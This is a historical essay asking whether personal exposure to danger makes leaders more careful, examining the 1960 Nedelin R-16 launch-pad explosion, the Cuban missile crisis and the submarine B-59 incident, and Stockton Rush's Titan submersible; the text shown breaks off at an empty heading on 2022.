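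This was the first test of a prototype, and nobody was attacking, so there was less reason to avoid draining it than there would have been with a missile in service, which is not much use if it has to go back to the factory after a fault. Draining would still have been awkward. Several of RussianSpaceWeb's sources agree that no procedure for it existed, and the corrosive propellants would have made this missile unusable for another attempt. Preparing a second one would have taken at least a month, so the launch would have missed the anniversary. If the original target really was July 1961, the programme would still have been more than six months ahead of it.

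Sources disagree about how much of the decision was Nedelin's. In PBS's *Mishaps of the Space Age* (2000), workers suggest draining the missile and he refuses. In KPI's account, the technical managers propose replacing the spent charges on the pad, and the military men agree. Its author wasn't a witness, since he reached Baikonur only in 1964, but his version fits how Yangel acted earlier in the autumn of 1960, when he sent the missile to the range with many technical problems unsolved. Nedelin had the final say, but he probably didn't have to overrule the engineers.

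The commission's members also faced the danger they were sending other people into. At least four of the 18 died in the explosion or from its effects, and Gerchik suffered severe burns. Titov, who is listed among the injured, had recognized the danger but could not order anyone to drain the missile.

### 24 October

The next day men removed hatches and did welding on the fully fuelled missile. The Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* later called this "one of the gravest violations of safety precautions", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster* reported in 1989.

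The crew still had to return the programming current distributor to zero. This device switched on the missile's systems one after another by moving through a fixed series of positions during flight, and tests had left it in the position it would normally reach after launch. On the way back to zero, it would pass a contact that opened a valve and started the second-stage engine. The designers had intended this contact as a backup in case the main ignition command failed in the air.

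Resetting the device would have been harmless if the missile had no power, but the crew had already connected the batteries. They may have done so early because they were worried about how the batteries would work in the cold. They had also burst the second stage's membranes, so only a single valve separated the propellants from the engine. According to KPI, the commission had approved the reset that afternoon for half an hour before launch, and had not considered that the batteries would be connected by then. In RussianSpaceWeb's account, the men in the command bunker noticed the wrong setting only after the power was on. By one account, an engineer carrying the only draft of the wiring diagram was not there to help because guards had refused to let him onto the pad. About 250 other people were on or near the pad.

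Nedelin did not have to be among them. The commission had gathered at a control station 800 metres away, where workers had built a wooden viewing terrace. When someone announced another half-hour delay, Nedelin demanded to be driven to the pad to find out what was going on. Eyewitnesses said he had received at least two calls from the Kremlin that day, possibly from Khrushchev himself, asking when the missile would fly. This is testimony from years later rather than a record of the calls, but Nedelin's daily reports make it believable.

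His subordinates followed him. Gerchik had a chair brought for Nedelin, who sat 15 to 20 metres from the missile. Gerchik also wrote in his memoirs that he asked the marshal to move away for safety. Nedelin refused, asking, "Am I not the officer just like the rest?" (Smolchenko, 2010, *Russia marks 50 years since horrific space launch disaster*). In Siddiqi's version, Nedelin first asked what there was to be afraid of.

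Shortly before 18:45, according to a second-hand account in the memoirs of Khrushchev's son Sergei, a witness in the bunker heard someone ask whether to move the distributor to zero, and someone else reply, "Go ahead." The second-stage engine fired straight down into the first stage's tanks, and the fireball grew to as much as 120 metres across. It caught men on the access platforms in their safety harnesses. A fence blocked others as they ran, and the fresh tar around the pad melted under their feet.

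Yangel survived because General Aleksandr Mrykin had invited him away for a cigarette a few minutes before the explosion. Siddiqi writes that they smoked in a bunker, while RussianSpaceWeb places Yangel outside the launch complex. Two engineers, one of them a non-smoker, went too, and according to Chertok they hoped to talk Yangel into another delay. When the missile exploded, Yangel tried to run back to the pad and colleagues had to restrain him.

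The death toll is still uncertain, but 92 is the best-documented figure. A few days after the explosion, the acting commander of the range signed a list that named 74 dead and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured later died, and searchers found the bodies of two more soldiers, which brings the total to 92. Oberg got nearly the same figure in 1990 by counting 54 names on the memorial at Baikonur and adding about 40 men whose bodies, a guide told him, had been sent home for burial. The Russian space agency cites Chertok's figure of 126 but gives a possible range of 60 to 150, and Siddiqi found estimates as high as 165. Chertok's figure is close to the 123 dead and injured on the commander's list, so it may include some people who survived.

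### How Nedelin's presence affected the others

Nedelin's closest associates defended his decision to go to the pad as dedication to the programme. Other veterans thought he only distracted the crew and made the pad less safe.

Nedelin's presence certainly drew people into danger. Lev Grishin, another of his deputies on the commission, was standing next to him and died of his burns 11 days later. Yevgeny Ostashev, who tested R-7s and had nothing to do with the R-16, also died. He had come to the pad to get Nedelin's signature on some paperwork. One survivor recalled that Nedelin had ordered him off the pad once his work was finished, so the marshal did not want everybody there. But a commander who sits beside a missile attracts staff and visitors even when he doesn't want them there.

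Nedelin may also have made the missile look safer than it was by sitting near it, where the soldiers could see him. Most of the names that Oberg read on the memorial belonged to soldiers aged 20 or 21, who could not judge the state of the wiring for themselves.

Nedelin's presence beside the missile was evidence that it was safe only if he would have been less likely to sit beside a dangerous one. For example, a soldier might think there is a 20 percent chance that the missile is dangerous. If a marshal would sit beside a safe missile nine times in ten and a dangerous one only one time in ten, seeing him there should lower the soldier's estimate to about 3 percent (0.02 ÷ 0.74). But if the marshal would sit there nine times in ten in either case, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. Nedelin was much closer to the second case. When Gerchik asked him to move, he appealed to his duty as an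 officer, which would have been the same beside any missile. Passengers who trusted Stockton Rush because he rode in his own submersible faced a similar problem.

No survivor seems to have said that Nedelin's chair reassured him, so this effect is only plausible. There is better evidence that Nedelin's presence silenced people. Gerchik could not clear the pad on the 23rd because the most senior person breaking the rule was his own superior. Nedelin's reply to him the next day made it harder still, since any officer who then asked to leave would have been admitting that he was more afraid than the marshal. It may also be significant that the engineers who wanted another delay tried to get Yangel alone, though they may have walked away only because they wanted to smoke and could not do so beside a leaking missile.

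Nedelin's rank accounts for part of this silence. He would have been hard to refuse even if he had ordered men to repair the fuelled missile from the terrace, 800 metres away. But his presence on the pad made it harder to object. Had he stayed away, Gerchik could have cleared the pad without asking his superior to leave, and anyone who objected could have pointed out that the marshal was risking other people's lives while keeping his own distance.

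It is less clear that his exposure changed his own decisions. Oberg suggests that he went onto the pad "perhaps to support his order", in which case he exposed himself only after making the decision. But he had also been on the pad during the fuelling, before there was anything to repair. The simplest explanation is that he thought an explosion very unlikely. If he had expected one, he might still have stayed out of pride, but he would probably not have sent for a chair. If he thought the risk was that low, sharing it gave him little reason to drain the missile.

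Habit helps to explain Slotin's confidence but not Nedelin's, because no R-16 had ever flown and this one had set off the wrong charges the evening before. Nedelin was relying on the engineers, who were working to a date that he and Yangel had promised. In *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015) hypothesize that the main cause was a flaw in the whole system of safety management, which they trace to cultural and political values. The fact that nobody spoke up for Titov supports their hypothesis, because one stubborn marshal alone would not account for it. If they are right, another commander in Nedelin's place might well have done the same.

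One of the main reasons for hurrying came from Khrushchev, Nedelin's superior, who was waiting in Moscow for a result and was in no danger from the missile. His case does not show whether exposure makes decision-makers more cautious, because he may not have known about the faults when he asked for news, if he did ask. Nedelin, who was responsible for authorising the work, could have reported a delay. Instead he went to the pad and put the pressure on the operators, who were even less able to refuse.

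### The inquiry and what changed

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, a senior party leader who later succeeded him, to investigate with a team of experts. They arrived the next morning. In their final report, they named the control system's design as the direct cause, since it allowed the valve to open when it should not have. They found that the fire would not have happened if the crew had reset the distributor before turning on the missile's power. They also criticised the test's managers for overconfidence in the missile's safety and for making decisions without thorough analysis.

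Brezhnev told the staff that the commission did not intend to punish anybody. "All guilty had been punished already," he reportedly said. This was true of Nedelin and Boris Konoplev, whose bureau had designed the control system and who had been overseeing its checks from a bus on the pad. But Yangel had shared responsibility for the decision and was alive, and Brezhnev's remark left out anyone in Moscow who had been pressing for a launch. It also treated the deaths of dozens of soldiers as incidental to the punishment of their superiors.

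The explosion killed Nedelin, the kind of careless decision-maker Taleb and Sandis hope exposure to risk will weed out, but it also killed Ostashev and many experienced engineers. Oberg thinks losing them probably explains why the missile's test flights went badly in 1961.

The investigators recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations, and better safety measures. They also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days so that testing could resume in November, so the rush continued after the disaster. The next R-16 flew on 2 February 1961, still five months before the July target that Smithsonian Magazine reports. KPI counts the launch as a success. The missile entered service that autumn.

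Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the families of other victims to give the same explanation. Even the local hospital had to ask repeatedly before the military would identify the chemical that had poisoned its patients. No Soviet publication described the accident until *Ogonyok* did in 1989. Investigators could still correct the missile's design in secret, but engineers elsewhere had little chance to learn how a commission full of experts had persuaded itself to go ahead with the repair.

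Nobody launches rockets from Baikonur on 24 October, a custom that people now associate with the disaster. A fire in a missile silo killed at least seven more people there on the same date in 1963. The rule is unwritten but still in force, according to *День, когда ракеты молчат* ("The day when the rockets are silent", 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Российская газета. The custom is an act of mourning and does not make launches on other days safer.

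In December 1966, after a Soyuz launch attempt failed on the pad, engineers had to decide what to do about the dangerous propellants in the spacecraft's tanks. Arkady Ostashev, whose brother Yevgeny had died beside the R-16, proposed draining the hydrogen peroxide immediately. RussianSpaceWeb reports that two colleagues argued for leaving it aboard to save time.

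## The Cuban missile crisis

Khrushchev was safe in Moscow when the R-16 explosion killed Nedelin. Two years later he sent missiles to Cuba, within range of Washington, and the resulting crisis put Moscow in danger too. John F. Kennedy, the American president, was about as exposed as Khrushchev, and Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, was more exposed than either. In late October 1962 all three thought war might be hours or days away. Kennedy and Khrushchev made concessions to avoid it, but Castro urged Khrushchev to destroy the United States if American troops invaded Cuba.

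### From the photographs to the settlement

On 16 October, aides showed Kennedy photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. For six days he discussed them in secret with a small group of advisers, the ExComm. He faked a cold on the 20th to leave a campaign tour and return to Washington, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers JFK Fakes Cold Cuban Missile Crisis Day Five* recounts. On the 22nd he went on television to tell the country about the missiles and announce that the navy would stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba. He called this a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war.

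On October 26, Khrushchev privately suggested that he would no longer need forces in Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their missiles from Turkey. That day a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey. On the 28th, Khrushchev announced over the radio that he was withdrawing the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

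The danger was greater than Washington knew. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him that Cuba held 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians. There were in fact 43,000 Soviet troops, some with nuclear cruise missiles within fifteen miles of the American naval base at Guantánamo, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010). The CIA thought that probably no nuclear warheads had arrived, but Blight and Lang report in *Dark Beyond Darkness* (2018) that the Soviet Union had shipped 162 to the island.

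### Kennedy turns away from an air strike

Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, so there is good evidence of his thinking before he knew how the crisis would end. On the first day he told his advisers, "We're going to take out these missiles," and the open question was how much else to bomb. But he also wondered aloud what difference the missiles made, since the Soviet Union could already blow up the United States. He had warned in September that he would not accept such weapons in Cuba, and he now told his advisers he should have said he didn't care.

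A president concerned only with his own survival might have left the missiles in Cuba, but doing so would have damaged Kennedy politically. His brother Robert, the attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that he told the president he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and that the president agreed.

By October 20 Kennedy preferred a blockade, for practical reasons as well as out of fear. The general who would have led the bombing said he expected his planes to destroy about 90 percent of the known missiles, and Soviet crews might fire the rest. Bombing would also kill Soviet soldiers. Kennedy expected Khrushchev to respond by seizing West Berlin, which the Americans could hardly defend without nuclear weapons. A blockade would give Khrushchev time to reconsider, and Kennedy could still bomb later.

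On October 21, Kennedy rejected several concessions suggested by Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, including a summit and the return of Guantánamo, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. Six days later, against most of his advisers, he argued for trading the American Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey for the missiles in Cuba, and said that any rational man would think the trade fair. His advisers worried that the NATO allies would feel betrayed. Kennedy answered that everybody's courage goes quickly when the blood starts to flow, and that the allies' would too.

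That evening President Kennedy sent his brother Robert to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Los Angeles Times' *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light* quotes Dobrynin's report, in which Robert Kennedy warned of a war "in which millions of Americans and Russians will die". Robert also said the Jupiter missiles would be gone in four or five months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, disclosed in 1987 that the president had prepared a fallback in which the United Nations would propose the same trade publicly, though nobody knows whether he would have used it.

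Kennedy said afterwards that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to a 1965 biography by his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later thought that the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as high as 1 in 100. The two men were estimating slightly different things, but their figures are still far apart for people who had sat through the same meetings. Because a loyal aide recorded Kennedy's remark after the event, it is better evidence of his fear than of the likelihood of war. If Kennedy did believe those odds at the time, he went ahead with a blockade that he thought might well lead to war, even though he had doubted whether the missiles mattered militarily.

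### The Joint Chiefs

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, also worked in Washington, and a Soviet missile aimed at the White House would have killed them too, but they wanted to attack Cuba. On 19 October Curtis LeMay, who commanded the air force, told Kennedy that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. When LeMay said the president was in a pretty bad fix, Kennedy replied that LeMay was personally in it with him.

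President Kennedy and General Curtis LeMay disagreed mainly about what Khrushchev would do. LeMay said that the Soviets would not retaliate for an air strike on Cuba if Kennedy made it plain that he would fight for Berlin. On that view, a strike carried little risk to anyone in Washington, so LeMay's own exposure gave him little reason to oppose it. According to two of Kennedy's aides, writing ten years later, the president complained after meeting with LeMay and the other chiefs that if he did what the generals wanted, nobody would be alive to tell them they had been wrong.

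Civilians made the same misjudgement. McNamara said in the Carnegie Endowment's *Four Miscalculations Almost Equaled One Nuclear War* (2001) that most of the president's military and civilian advisers had recommended attacking Cuba, and only because they believed there were no nuclear warheads on the island. His count is rough, because he was describing a mistake he thought others had made and advisers changed their positions from day to day. But on 27 October the Joint Chiefs were still recommending a large air strike no later than Monday the 29th, followed by an invasion seven days later. The invading troops would have faced defenders with short-range nuclear weapons.

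LeMay was partly right about Khrushchev, who knew how many more weapons the Americans had and did back down. But LeMay was predicting how the Soviet leadership would respond to a threat, and an invasion would have left some decisions to Soviet officers in Cuba.

### Helicopters and families

Some of Kennedy's advisers had places reserved in shelters outside Washington. Time reported that under one plan, helicopters would pick up the president and about fifty others from the White House South Lawn and take them to a command post under 600 feet of stone in the Blue Ridge Mountains. The military had its own bunker inside a mountain near the Pennsylvania border. Neither shelter was much use without warning, and a missile from Cuba would have reached Washington within minutes.

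Officials also worried about their families. *Half a century ago, world perched on brink of nuclear war* describes tensions at home that "doubled the anxieties" of the men trying to prevent a war. In PBS's *Recordings of Jacqueline Kennedy Offer Rare Glimpse of Life With JFK*, Jacqueline Kennedy recalls begging the president not to send her and the children away. She told him that if there was no room in the White House shelter, she would stand on the lawn, because "I want to die with you". Robert Kennedy reportedly told an aide that he would not use his place in the evacuation and would stay home with his family.

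On 22 October, the day of Kennedy's speech, the navy evacuated nearly 3,000 dependents from Guantánamo in less than five hours, while their husbands and fathers stayed, Overton writes in the Army War College's *War Room*.

Kennedy had the best bunker place of any official, yet he was among the most cautious people in the deliberations. This is evidence against the idea that shelters make leaders bolder, which would predict that officials with bunker places were readier to fight. For several of these officials, taking a place also meant leaving a wife and children behind, so having one could not have removed much of what they feared.

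### Khrushchev changes his mind, twice

On the evening of 22 October, before he knew what Kennedy would say on television, Khrushchev was already worried about war. He told the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, that he had only wanted to deter an attack on Cuba. The tragedy, he said, was that the Americans might attack, the Soviets would respond, and it could end in a big war.

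None of this showed in what Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and Castro. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 23, 1962*, he accused the United States of taking "the path of aggressive actions" against Cuba and the Soviet Union. He sent Castro an equally fierce message the same day. Castro read it aloud in a speech, *Castro Addresses Conference* (1992), and said that after receiving it he could not imagine any withdrawal.

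By October 25, 1962, Khrushchev was preparing to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The United States had put its bombers and long-range missiles on the highest alert short of war, and Khrushchev took Kennedy's latest reply as a sign that an attack was coming, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *As Seen by the US*. An official's notes of that day's Presidium meeting are in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962). Khrushchev said that the missiles might have to go, "because if we fire, they will also fire". He also argued that the Soviet Union could hit America from its own territory and that an American promise not to invade would save Cuba for two or three years. He insisted that this was not cowardice and said that Kennedy was the frightened one, like a man who takes a wooden knife on his first bear hunt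 so that he can clean his trousers.

Khrushchev's next letter to Kennedy was long and personal. The American embassy translated it and cabled it to Washington on October 26 (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). Khrushchev wrote that he had taken part in two wars and knew that a war ends only when it has "rolled through cities and villages". He argued that only lunatics or suicides would attack the United States from Cuba, and that the Soviets "want to live". He compared the crisis to a knotted rope. If both leaders kept pulling, the knot would become too tight for either of them to untie.

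The next day, Khrushchev himself dictated a new letter that added the missiles in Turkey to his demands, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of that day's Presidium meeting. The meeting notes also show him reasoning that the Americans had not attacked yet and probably would not dare to now. Because he asked for more when he thought war was less likely, the new demand need not count against the idea that he softened as he became more afraid.

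Khrushchev's confidence lasted about a day. By the morning of the 28th he had news of the U-2, a telegram in which Castro predicted an attack within 72 hours, and then Dobrynin's account of Robert Kennedy's warning. According to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, he also heard a false report that Kennedy was about to make another television address, which could have announced an attack. Khrushchev told the Presidium that Soviet forces had orders to strike back if the Americans attacked. He then said, according to notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." He had the reply read on the radio because he thought a diplomatic cable might be too slow.

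Khrushchev explained himself to Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak leader, on 30 October. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962) quotes him as saying that "we really were on the verge of war". He said that missiles hidden in the ground and on submarines would survive any first strike, so starting a war would gain nothing and would kill millions, "in our country too". He also claimed that the missiles in Cuba had never had much military importance and that he had won.

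Khrushchev had reason to put it this way, because other communists were accusing him of surrender. His claim that the missiles hardly mattered is hard to believe, since he had shipped them across the Atlantic in secret. But he had been talking about a big war since October 22 and about dismantling the missiles since October 25, so he did not invent the fear later as an excuse. He feared what war would do to the Soviet Union, and he never mentioned his own death separately.

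### Castro's letter

Castro stayed up with the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, until seven in the morning on 27 October, dictating and redrafting a message to Khrushchev. He told Alekseev that there was a 95 percent chance the Americans would attack.

In *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev*, Castro (1962) thought an American air strike on the missile sites more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union must not let them then strike it first with nuclear weapons, and this would be the time to eliminate the danger for good. Alekseev asked whether he meant that the Soviet Union should strike first. Castro said he did not want to put it so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, "we should wipe them off the face of the earth".

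Khrushchev was appalled. In his 30 October reply to Castro, included in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), he called the proposal wrong and pointed out that it would start a world war in which Cuba would burn first. He wrote that Communists were fighting imperialism "not in order to die".

Castro protested that Khrushchev had misread him. According to *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (Alekseev, 1962), Castro said that he had never suggested striking first in the middle of the crisis, and had meant a strike only after an attack on Cuba, when "Soviet people would be perishing together with the Cubans". Alekseev replied that Moscow had fully understood this condition. Castro's proposal was conditional, but he also thought an attack was almost certain, though he considered an invasion less likely than bombing.

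Castro's remark about people perishing together is important because it dates from October 1962, whereas his fuller statements came decades later, when he was defending the letter. He told a conference in Havana in 1992 that everyone in Cuba had been resigned to the idea "that we would disappear". According to the History News Network, McNamara, who was there, asked him whether he would have recommended using the weapons and what he thought would have happened to Cuba. McNamara said in the documentary *The Fog of War* that Castro replied that he had recommended it, and that Cuba would have been totally destroyed.

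Castro was the leader in the greatest danger and also the readiest for nuclear war. He may still have feared death and understood the weapons. If he thought that the attack was 95 percent certain and that he would die in it, restraint could lower his risk of death by at most 5 percentage points. He also valued something more than survival. In his 1992 speech he said that Cuba had accepted the missiles to strengthen the socialist countries as a group, and would have refused them if they had been only for its own defence. He said Cubans would have felt no right to ask others to risk war for them while avoiding danger themselves.

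He described the Soviet and Cuban troops as "totally calm" in extreme danger, and he remembered that news of the settlement brought indignation and no relief. Soldiers who had given up hope of surviving might well have been calm.

Castro wrote his letter without knowing that Khrushchev had already suggested terms to Kennedy. He said in 1992 that he would have accepted an honourable settlement if anyone had asked him. In 2010 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that, knowing what he now knew, "it wasn't worth it all", but the Miami Herald reports that he later defended the letter again.

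Others on the island drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. Nikolai Beloborodov, who commanded the Soviet warheads there, was discussing the use of even the smaller ones when he said that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war" (National Security Archive, *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, 2022).

### Submarine B-59

The Soviet navy had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American ships hunted them with sonar and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. According to Kennedy's brother, when McNamara described the method on 24 October, the president covered his mouth with his hand and asked whether the first clash could be with almost anything but a submarine. The navy continued to hunt the submarines in this way.

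On 27 October 1962, the US Navy cornered the Soviet submarine B-59. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the heat inside was extreme, and the crew had little idea what was happening in the outside world. The captain was Valentin Savitsky. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also aboard.

Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept team, gave the most famous account. He said the explosions went on for hours. Then, with the submarine still under water, Savitsky decided that war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. "We will die, but we will sink them all," Orlov remembered him shouting. Savitsky then talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and surfaced.

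In an interview described by the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the crisis aboard B-59 came after it had surfaced. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower at night and met searchlights, low aircraft and gunfire. He took this for an attack, called for an urgent dive and the torpedo, and tried to get below, but a signalman and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

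Ketov was not aboard B-59, and Orlov was not on its tower. Arkhipov was on the tower, but he avoided the subject of the torpedo in his only public account, given in 1997. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and firing more than 300 shells, and a captain too dazzled to understand what was happening. He then said only that a commander in that position could have dived instinctively and never learned that the plane was firing past him. Arkhipov disliked publicity and wanted to protect the navy's reputation, so his silence about the torpedo is weak evidence that nobody called for its use. American deck logs confirm the practice charges and the surfacing but could not record what Savitsky said.

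The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes Thomas Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, as saying in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", which goes further than the evidence. In Orlov's version, Savitsky calmed down after talking to two officers, and in Ketov's, a blocked stairway helped prevent the launch. The accounts agree that Savitsky was in immediate danger and misread it. Arkhipov was exposed to the same guns in the same place, but had a few more seconds to look. Once Savitsky believed that the war had started and that he was about to die, holding back the torpedo no longer seemed likely to save him.

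### Whether fear prevented a war

Serhii Plokhy argues in *Nuclear Folly* (2021) that Kennedy and Khrushchev made one mistake after another, and avoided war because neither believed he could win a nuclear war or was willing to accept the losses that winning would involve. Martin Sherwin, in *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020), attributes the outcome more to luck. The two explanations are compatible, because even a frightened leader in Washington or Moscow could not control what a captain in the Atlantic did.

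The timing supports Plokhy. In eleven days, Kennedy moved from favoring an air strike to ordering a blockade to accepting a trade. He had planned to bomb an anti-aircraft site if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but he held off when they did. Khrushchev prepared to withdraw when he thought an attack was coming, asked for better terms when he thought it was not, and gave way when the danger seemed to return. We would expect this pattern if the perceived risk of war drove their decisions.

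It is much harder to show that personal risk drove the leaders' decisions. About 185 million people lived in the United States, so even if Kennedy gave each of their lives only a millionth of the weight he gave his own, his own death would have added only about half a percent to the total weight of the deaths. Robert Kennedy wrote that the thought of children dying troubled his brother most. A president ready to die but not to lose his children might have made the same choices.

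Both leaders had also been exposed to the risk when they created the crisis. Kennedy had backed an invasion of Cuba by exiles in 1961 and then a campaign of sabotage. Khrushchev approved the missiles in the spring of 1962, after his missile commander reportedly assured him that palm trees would hide them. American bombers could already reach Moscow, but Khrushchev thought the risk was small because he didn't expect the Americans to find the missiles before they were ready.

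Comparing Khrushchev with his critics gives no clearer answer. The Chinese leaders, who were further from the danger, accused him of giving in to the Americans, as one would expect if safety makes people bold. But Castro, who was closer to the danger than any of them, was even angrier.

Soviet leaders did not count on Castro's exposure to the risk of nuclear war to make him careful. They had promised to leave him nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons that American intelligence had not noticed, according to an account quoted in dwkcommentaries' *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, spent most of November in Havana trying to repair relations. He came to think that the weapons should return to the Soviet Union, and told Castro that Soviet law forbade handing them over, although no such law existed. The last warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

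## Stockton Rush and the Titan submersible

Unlike Kennedy and Khrushchev, Stockton Rush did not have to guess what an opponent would do next. He ran OceanGate, a small American company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible it had designed and built. On 18 June 2023 he was piloting the Titan when its hull collapsed about 3,350 metres down, killing him, an expert on the wreck and three customers. Nobody survives a hull failure at that depth, so Rush faced the same danger as his passengers. No government had set him a deadline, and as chief executive he could have cancelled the dive.

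### The hull

The water pressure at the wreck of the Titanic is nearly 380 times the air pressure at sea level. Submersibles that go this deep usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the load evenly, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. The Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with walls five inches thick, a titanium ring glued to each end, and a titanium dome over each ring. Rush chose carbon fibre largely because it was light. A lighter submersible could carry more people and didn't need a specially built ship to launch it.

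The builders of Titan's hull wound thin sheets of resin-soaked fibre into a layer about an inch thick, baked it, and glued the next layer on top, until they had five. This left wrinkles in the fibre and gaps in the glue. Small flaws like these can grow as the hull is squeezed and released on each dive, until neighbouring layers separate, which engineers call delamination. Separate layers buckle much more easily than a solid wall because resistance to bending rises roughly with the cube of thickness. A five-inch wall split completely into sheets of one, two and two inches would keep only about a seventh of its resistance (1 + 8 + 8 = 17, against 125). The wreckage had splits in those places, though investigators couldn't tell how far one of them had spread before the hull collapsed.

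OceanGate originally wanted a hull that could make 10,000 dives, but it never found out how many the Titan could survive. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) describes the tests of the final design. The cylinder's calculated implosion depth was about 7,500 metres, but a one-third-scale model imploded at the equivalent of 2,800. Engineers stopped testing a second model at 2,500 because it was about to fail. OceanGate then changed the construction method and moved on to a full-size hull, which passed a pressure test at 4,200 metres, about 9 percent deeper than the Titanic wreck.

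### The alarm

Rush relied on a monitoring system to make up for what he didn't know about the hull. Cracking fibres make a noise, and the system used eight acoustic sensors inside the hull to count every burst above a set loudness as a hit. The pilot's display turned yellow at 30 hits and red above 50. OceanGate assumed that a failing hull would get noisier gradually, as its earlier hulls and models had. It also assumed that this would give the pilot time to come up, which took about two and a half hours from the Titanic.

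Rush had some expert support for relying on Titan's monitoring system to warn of hull failure. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) cites a consulting engineer who wrote in 2018 that the system should detect an approaching failure early enough to prevent a catastrophe. A University of Washington engineer told the inquiry that the system was useful only between dives, for deciding whether the hull was fit to dive again. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that nobody had tested whether the warning would come in time. Rush refused to let his engineers add an audible alarm, and no Titan dive ended early because of a warning from the system.

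### Lochridge and the experts' letter, 2018

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations and chief pilot, inspected the first Titan hull as the engineers handed it over to his team. His report of 18 January 2018 listed 26 components that needed attention. He had seen delamination and porosity in the ends cut off the cylinder, and later said these pieces were "like Swiss cheese". He wanted more testing before anyone went down in it.

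Rush met Lochridge the next day for two hours and recorded the conversation. He acknowledged that Lochridge had serious concerns about the vessel's safety at the most fundamental level, so he had understood the objection. OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later, citing an "impasse" over the hull. When Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him. The agency had a backlog and never started its investigation, and Lochridge withdrew the complaint that December.

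More than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could have consequences ranging "from minor to catastrophic". The U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation*, a page of exhibits, dates the letter to 27 March 2018. The signatories wanted him to follow the rules of a classification society, an independent body that checks a vessel's design and construction. Rush telephoned the man who had started the letter. According to one signatory, Rush said classification was "too expensive" and "not doable". OceanGate later argued on its website that classification wasn't enough to ensure safety because it didn't check how a company ran its dives. That was a fair point, but it didn't justify going without classification.

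Rush did take some precautions with his own life and other people's. In June 2018 his staff lowered the empty Titan to 4,000 metres on a line. Crews then took it to about 2,500 metres, and in December Rush went down alone to 3,939 metres. Each sensor recorded 153 acoustic incidents on that dive. OceanGate announced that it had "completely" validated the engineering and the hull.

### The cracked hull, 2019

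The following April, Rush took three people to 3,760 metres. One of them, Karl Stanley, who owned and piloted his own submersible, heard noises like gunshots. He wrote to Rush that the noises suggested a defect in one part of the hull, which might be getting "spongy", and asked what would make him stop diving. In the reply quoted by the U.S. Coast Guard, Rush said he was planning up to five more dives, partly to gather acoustic data, but didn't say what would make him stop.

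Tony Nissen, the director of engineering, refused to approve that summer's expedition to the Titanic. Then, on 29 May, a pilot found a crack in the hull that turned out to be about four feet long. A former manager told investigators that Rush wanted to grind out the crack, reassemble the submersible and dive again within three weeks. Nissen said the hull was no longer usable. OceanGate cancelled the expedition. Its support ship had withdrawn, and Rush gave that as the reason. The company didn't tell its waiting customers about the crack. It fired Nissen in July but scrapped the hull after further tests.

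Lochridge and the specialists had warned about this first hull, and it had failed after 49 dives, only some of them deep. Rush now had direct evidence that he had been wrong about it, but he replaced it with another carbon-fibre hull.

### The bang, 2022

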